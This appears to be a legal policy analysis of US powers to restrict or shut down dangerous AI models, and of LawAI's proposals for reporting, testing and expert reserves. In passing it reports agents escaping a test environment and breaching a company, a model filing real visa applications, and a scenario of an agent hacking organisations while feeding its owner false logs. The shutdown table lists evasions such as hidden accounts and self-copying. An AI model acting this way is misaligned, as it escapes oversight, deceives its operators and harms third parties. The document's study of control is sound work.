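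The other is an EAR rule that allows "is informed" letters when an item might go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a customer in Canada, which might justify some controls outside the listed countries but does not explain a ban that also covered Anthropic's own vetted staff.

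Critics mainly object that a customer who types a question and reads the answer has not received the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the argument. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Fable users never see the model's weights, architecture or code.

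Commerce's best answer is that rivals can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release under the rule.

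BIS's past advice also supports the critics. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that current law does not go that far. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because one chamber's view in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018.

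The Harvard Law Review essay suggests another defence for Anthropic, the exemption for published software. This defence looks weak because the millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not download it or pass it on.

The critics have the better argument about ordinary users. Without *Chevron* deference, a judge would not have to accept Commerce's reading of "release". The government's case is much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights. But the order achieved its purpose before any judge considered it, and HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may get companies better results than suing.

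Commerce's ability to send another letter also gives it influence over companies that have not received one. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release. HSF Kramer doubts that companies can safely refuse to take part. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

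Bullock and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2024. They expected new uses of export controls on AI soon, identified "is informed" letters as the fast way to impose them, and warned that access by foreign nationals inside the country could count as an export. They did not foresee that Commerce would treat ordinary use of a hosted model as an export, or that a ban on foreigners would cut off Americans as well. They also expected the main legal dispute to be over free speech, but in June most of the argument was about the meaning of "export" and "release", although Legion's complaint included a claim about protected information.

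### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to let presidents respond to foreign threats with economic measures, and most US sanctions rest on it. Of the 71 national emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act when Bullock and colleagues wrote, 65 relied solely or mainly on IEEPA. To use it, a president must work through several requirements:

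1. **A foreign threat.** There must be an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
2. **A declared emergency.** The President must declare a national emergency over that threat.
3. **A foreign party.** The order must concern a transaction or property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President may then investigate, regulate or prohibit it, and may use licences to do so.
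4. **No exception.** The Act does not cover personal communications, or "information" and "informational materials".

Under IEEPA, the government could require a US developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, or a foreign developer to pass one before selling in the United States. Bullock and colleagues suggest both. IEEPA avoids much of the dispute over the June order, because selling a subscription to a foreign customer is plainly a transaction even if it is not an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

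IEEPA also has an exception for informational materials, and Bullock and colleagues thought it unclear whether this protects model weights sent overseas. A chatbot's written answers seem closer to the ordinary meaning of "information" than weights do, and Legion made this argument in its complaint. Partly for this reason, the Harvard Law Review essay argues that IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order than the EAR. It adds that Treasury, which administers sanctions, has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

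The Biden administration used IEEPA for AI in January 2024, when Commerce proposed a rule that would require US cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers were and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. The rule was meant to stop foreign developers from getting around the chip controls by renting American chips over the internet. The administration based it on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In a crisis over an AI model capable of hacking, a president might also be able to use an existing declaration, provided the threat came substantially from abroad.

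President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on most imports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Six justices agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

This has little effect on LawAI's reading, which relies on the powers to regulate and prohibit transactions. The Court described those powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans who trade with them. A licence requirement for foreign sales of an AI model fits that description and raises no revenue.

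Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the passage that is riskier for an AI order. They applied the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. They also held it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose any in half a century. A challenger could use the same argument against a licensing regime for the whole AI industry. The argument would be weaker against an order blocking foreign sales of one model, which would look more like an ordinary sanction. Three other justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary in the tariff case, so the passage does not bind lower courts.

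### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only power discussed here that could in theory close a data centre with no foreign connection. Once the President has proclaimed a war or national emergency, the section allows the government to close or take over certain equipment if the President considers doing so necessary for national security or defence. It covers radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

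Computers give off weak radio signals as they run, and processors typically work at a few gigahertz, well within that range. Read literally, the radiation part could therefore cover almost any server. The navigation part is harder to satisfy. The government would have to argue that a networked computer is a navigational aid because its AI system could help someone find their way. Bullock and colleagues think the definition could "arguably" include most machines developers use to train and run AI.

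The institute still thinks the power is unlikely to be used, because using it this way would be unprecedented and it is unclear whether courts would accept it. The end of *Chevron* further weakens the government's position. Courts now adopt the best reading of a statute instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one, and the best reading of a phrase about navigational aids is unlikely to include a building full of AI chips. Any order broad enough to cover the industry would also invite a major questions challenge, in which the three justices' view of emergency statutes would count against the government.

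A president might try it anyway if a model were about to cause a disaster, because a data centre can shut down in minutes and a lawsuit takes at least days. But the company could ask a judge for an emergency order to reopen, and the government would then have to defend the shutdown under its weakest statute in the middle of the emergency.

### Applying these powers to the three situations

A company training a model in its own US data centre has exported nothing. BIS could still send it an "is informed" letter about the weights, which would bar employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from accessing them. That could badly slow a developer that relies on foreign researchers, but the remaining staff could continue the training run. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might also exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

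IEEPA does not fit the training run either, because the Act requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and this danger would come from an American company's work at home. A foreign investor might let the President argue that the company's property involves a foreign interest, but would not change the source of the danger. Evidence that foreign spies were about to steal the weights would help meet the requirement, though an order based on it would more naturally require better security than an end to training. That leaves section 606(c), despite its problems. A purely domestic run with American staff and no foreign backers is effectively beyond the reach of export controls and IEEPA.

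The June order is a direct precedent for acting quickly on the hosted model, though it does not establish that such action is legal. A second order might also work less well. American users lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. A developer that can check nationality could comply with a similar order, or one issued under IEEPA, and still serve Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

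These powers are weakest once the weights are public, because the exemption for published software then applies. Even the 2025 rule on model weights left out open models, since nobody can practically contain them after release, as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. BIS would have to act before the upload, when posting the files could still count as an export, but the First Amendment objection is also strongest then. After the upload, BIS could use the rule on "support" to stop Americans from helping a foreign weapons programme use its copy. Section 606(c), on its broadest reading, might let the President shut down machines in the United States that were running the model, but it would not affect copies abroad.

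## The new powers and government capacity that LawAI recommends

Existing law gives the President no dependable way to stop a US company from training a dangerous model in its own data centre. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by LawAI's director and one of its senior research fellows, recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the staff, information and legal tools they would need to regulate well later. It does not recommend asking Congress for much broader emergency powers.

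The essay, dated April 20, appeared under only its two authors' names, but it comes close to an institutional programme. LawAI announced in its 2025 annual report that it would emphasise the approach in its 2026 work. Bullock (2026) later called the approach "a sort of organizing principle and guiding philosophy" for the institute's research and consulting.

### The argument for radical optionality

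Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large consequences for national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
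4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

LawAI addresses the essay to readers who think transformative AI is possible, and does not try to prove that it is coming. Its main reason for not writing detailed rules yet is uncertainty. It argues that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and cites a 1992 US law on home audio taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

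LawAI also rejects leaving AI entirely to the market. Hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely, and transformative AI might have comparable military uses. LawAI also opposes requiring developers to prove a system safe before building it, because regulation can itself do harm and research would continue in authoritarian countries.

The remaining option is preparation, on which LawAI would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". It argues that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the investment many times over. This reasoning works better for money than for political capital. By LawAI's own count, only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law, so a campaign for one bill can easily crowd out another.

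Preparation also has to finish before the crisis begins. Winter and Bullock accept that real regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they give no test for when those conditions are met. Officials and companies may well disagree about that, as they did in June about how dangerous the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was.

### Finding out about a danger

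Winter and Bullock want companies to report regularly to a federal agency on matters such as safety test results and the protection of model weights, because officials cannot stop a training run they do not know about. Several states already require developers to publish their safety policies, but a confidential report can contain details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. The burden on companies would be small, and Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned BIS rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

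Regular reports would also give officials practice in reading test results. After several years, they would notice an abnormal result sooner, and they would already have a secure way to share it with other agencies.

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed gaps in the existing reporting rules. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

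The federal government has since asked AI developers for more disclosure. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's new AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

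A company that stayed silent would probably face no penalty unless officials relied on a statute such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A reporting law would make clear whether silence carries a penalty.

Reports rely on the company's own account, so Winter and Bullock would add audits. Government or independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Audits cost companies more than reports do, but Winter and Bullock think a well-designed system would keep the burden fairly small.

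LawAI also recommends federal protection for employees who report a serious danger when nobody has broken the law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover disclosures to an appropriate agency about "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security.

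LawAI's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing an equally capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, so an engineer who objected would have had no violation to report. If a company concealed what it was training, an employee might be the government's only source of information.

### Testing, triggers and security

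The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close. They also want Congress to expand its role and fund it properly, noting that its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much money.

A stronger CAISI could make an emergency order more accurate. In the dispute over Fable 5, a well-staffed evaluator could have quickly checked whether weaker models could produce the same exploit, and the answer might have changed what Commerce demanded.

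LawAI also proposes "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Congress could, for instance, require stricter security once government tests show that a model gives real help with biological weapons. Congress would set the consequence in advance, and officials would have to show that the condition had occurred. The consequence could be a temporary halt, although Winter and Bullock don't give that example.

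It is hard to choose a condition that stays relevant. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency write and update such definitions. They accept that giving agencies such important decisions can raise constitutional problems. If a rule could halt a frontier model, the major questions doctrine would require Congress to delegate the power to make it very clearly.

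LawAI also recommends detailed federal security standards for AI developers, which would be voluntary but could become a condition of federal grants and contracts. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model before release can delay the release if nobody has stolen the weights, but neither a delay nor a US order will remove a copy that a foreign government already has.

### Bringing in outside experts

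Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important part of building government capacity, and one of their suggestions is a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts for emergencies. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a joint report by LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, develops the idea in detail. O'Brien, Williams and four colleagues wrote the report. Two of the six, Mackenzie Arnold and Alexandra Jumper, work at LawAI.

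O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the people who could help in an AI crisis work outside government, and that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. They studied three of these routes closely:

- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** let the government share the cost of an expert's pay with the home employer. They exclude for-profit companies, including the frontier developers.
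- **Expert and consultant appointments** are open to people from companies, who may not do work that regular agency employees already do.
- **Schedule A appointments** allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so an expert might have to accept a large pay cut.

Security clearances add more delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. Others own shares or options in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest. Few would sell them to do a few weeks of government work.

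O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations, including faster security clearances, a new hiring authority and contracts that keep experts on retainer. They think only one of the six, a reserve corps, might be enough by itself. The government would vet and clear members in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. Members would have pay and job protections similar to those of military reservists.

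This would remove much of the delay but not the conflicts of interest. The people who best understand a company's model usually work for that company or a rival, so they have a financial interest in whether the government stops the model. A reserve would need enough academics and independent researchers for a court or the public to trust its advice.

The government has adopted part of the idea. A presidential memorandum directs the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. The memorandum does not guarantee a working reserve. The DPA's reserve of executives, for example, sat idle.

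### Why the authors left out broader emergency powers

Winter and Bullock explain why they do not recommend that Congress "radically expand the scope of emergency authorities like the Defense Production Act". They write that AI governance research long focused on such powers because the disasters it usually considers, such as humans losing control of a superintelligent system or terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, call for fast executive action. As models have improved, they have become more worried that a government could use the same powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents.

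LawAI uses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. In its view, the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime in order to punish a US company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. But LawAI also notes that a president might need to take the same steps in a real emergency. If a model were dangerous, officials might want to remove its developer from military supply chains or force the company to change the model. A law broad enough to let them do this quickly could also be used against a company that had merely refused the government's terms.

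LawAI thinks this problem has no complete solution. One partial remedy it favours is to let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Researchers would develop tests for this, and Congress would bar officials from using systems that failed. That might prevent some abuses carried out with AI, but it would not stop an official from sending a company an unjustified order.

Their argument applies most strongly to broad powers. A narrow law that defined the danger, limited an order to a few weeks and required a judge to review it promptly might be harder to abuse than the vague statutes presidents already have. Those statutes remain available whether or not Congress adds to them. Winter and Bullock do not propose a narrow law of this kind. Bullock's current research includes emergency powers, according to Lawfare's *Cybersecurity & Tech* page, so more work may follow.

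Critics could object that greater capacity will encourage overreach, because regulators with new powers may see problems that don't exist. Winter and Bullock call the concern legitimate and do not promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. But they argue that deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted, and that Congress and the White House should supervise them closely. They add that reporting, testing, hiring and security measures give officials little power to abuse.

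The list's modest content is a better defence than White House supervision, which would offer little protection in a case like Anthropic's, where the pressure came from the administration itself. But a government with good information and no clear power to act on it may be tempted to stretch an old statute. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, includes "legal authorities" among the things governments should rapidly build. The essay gives far more detail on gathering information than on what officials could order once they had it.

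### What LawAI staff said after the summer's incidents

Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's managing director of US law and policy, spoke at an August 24 event on AI agents that had escaped their test environments. In remarks LawAI published, Arnold said voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

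Most of this fits the essay, which recommends incident reports among other reporting rules. The demand for investigations is more specific, and the tone is more urgent. In April, Winter and Bullock had hoped, and even expected, that governments would never need a dramatic regulatory response at short notice. Arnold's "response capabilities" could mean trained teams and agreed procedures, or new legal powers, so the phrase is too general to count as a proposal for a shutdown power.

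In December, Arnold and Amdur argued in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) that Congress, rather than the states, must act decisively now to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. Winter and Bullock also give the federal government the main responsibility for regulating frontier models, and they treat state transparency laws as a second-best option that Congress should not remove until it settles on a federal approach. The call for decisive action does not by itself show a change of position, because it could mean either the reporting and testing that the essay recommends or much stricter controls.

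### The AI Kill Switch Act and its critics

In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which proposes a power that Winter and Bullock did not recommend. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems considered capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach.

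A power based on what a system can do would not depend on a foreign customer or a shortage of chips, so it could apply directly to the hosted model and perhaps to the model still in training, which existing law barely covers. But it could also allow an order against a system that has harmed nobody. A lawful company's protection would depend on what evidence the department needed and how soon a judge could review the order.

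Kevin Frazier has criticised such powers in two articles. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Careful drafting could answer much of this objection. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. Drafting would help less here, because a capability test encourages officials to act on a forecast.

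Even a lawful shutdown order might not work. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and legally. If companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. They also found that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

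They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, each of which can fail:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
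| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and the facility's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

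Cutting a data centre's grid connection may not shut it down, because backup power can keep it running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened. They also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI system that can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order.

One of LawAI's scenarios shows a gap in its recommendations. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, modifies it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending its owner false logs. The model's original developer controls neither the agent nor the machines, so it cannot switch the agent off. Officials might learn from the reports of about five frontier developers that the original model was dangerous, but they would probably not learn where this copy was running. Running a model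 takes far less computing power than training one, so the government would have to search smaller sites, and many more of them, than the data centres where developers train their models.
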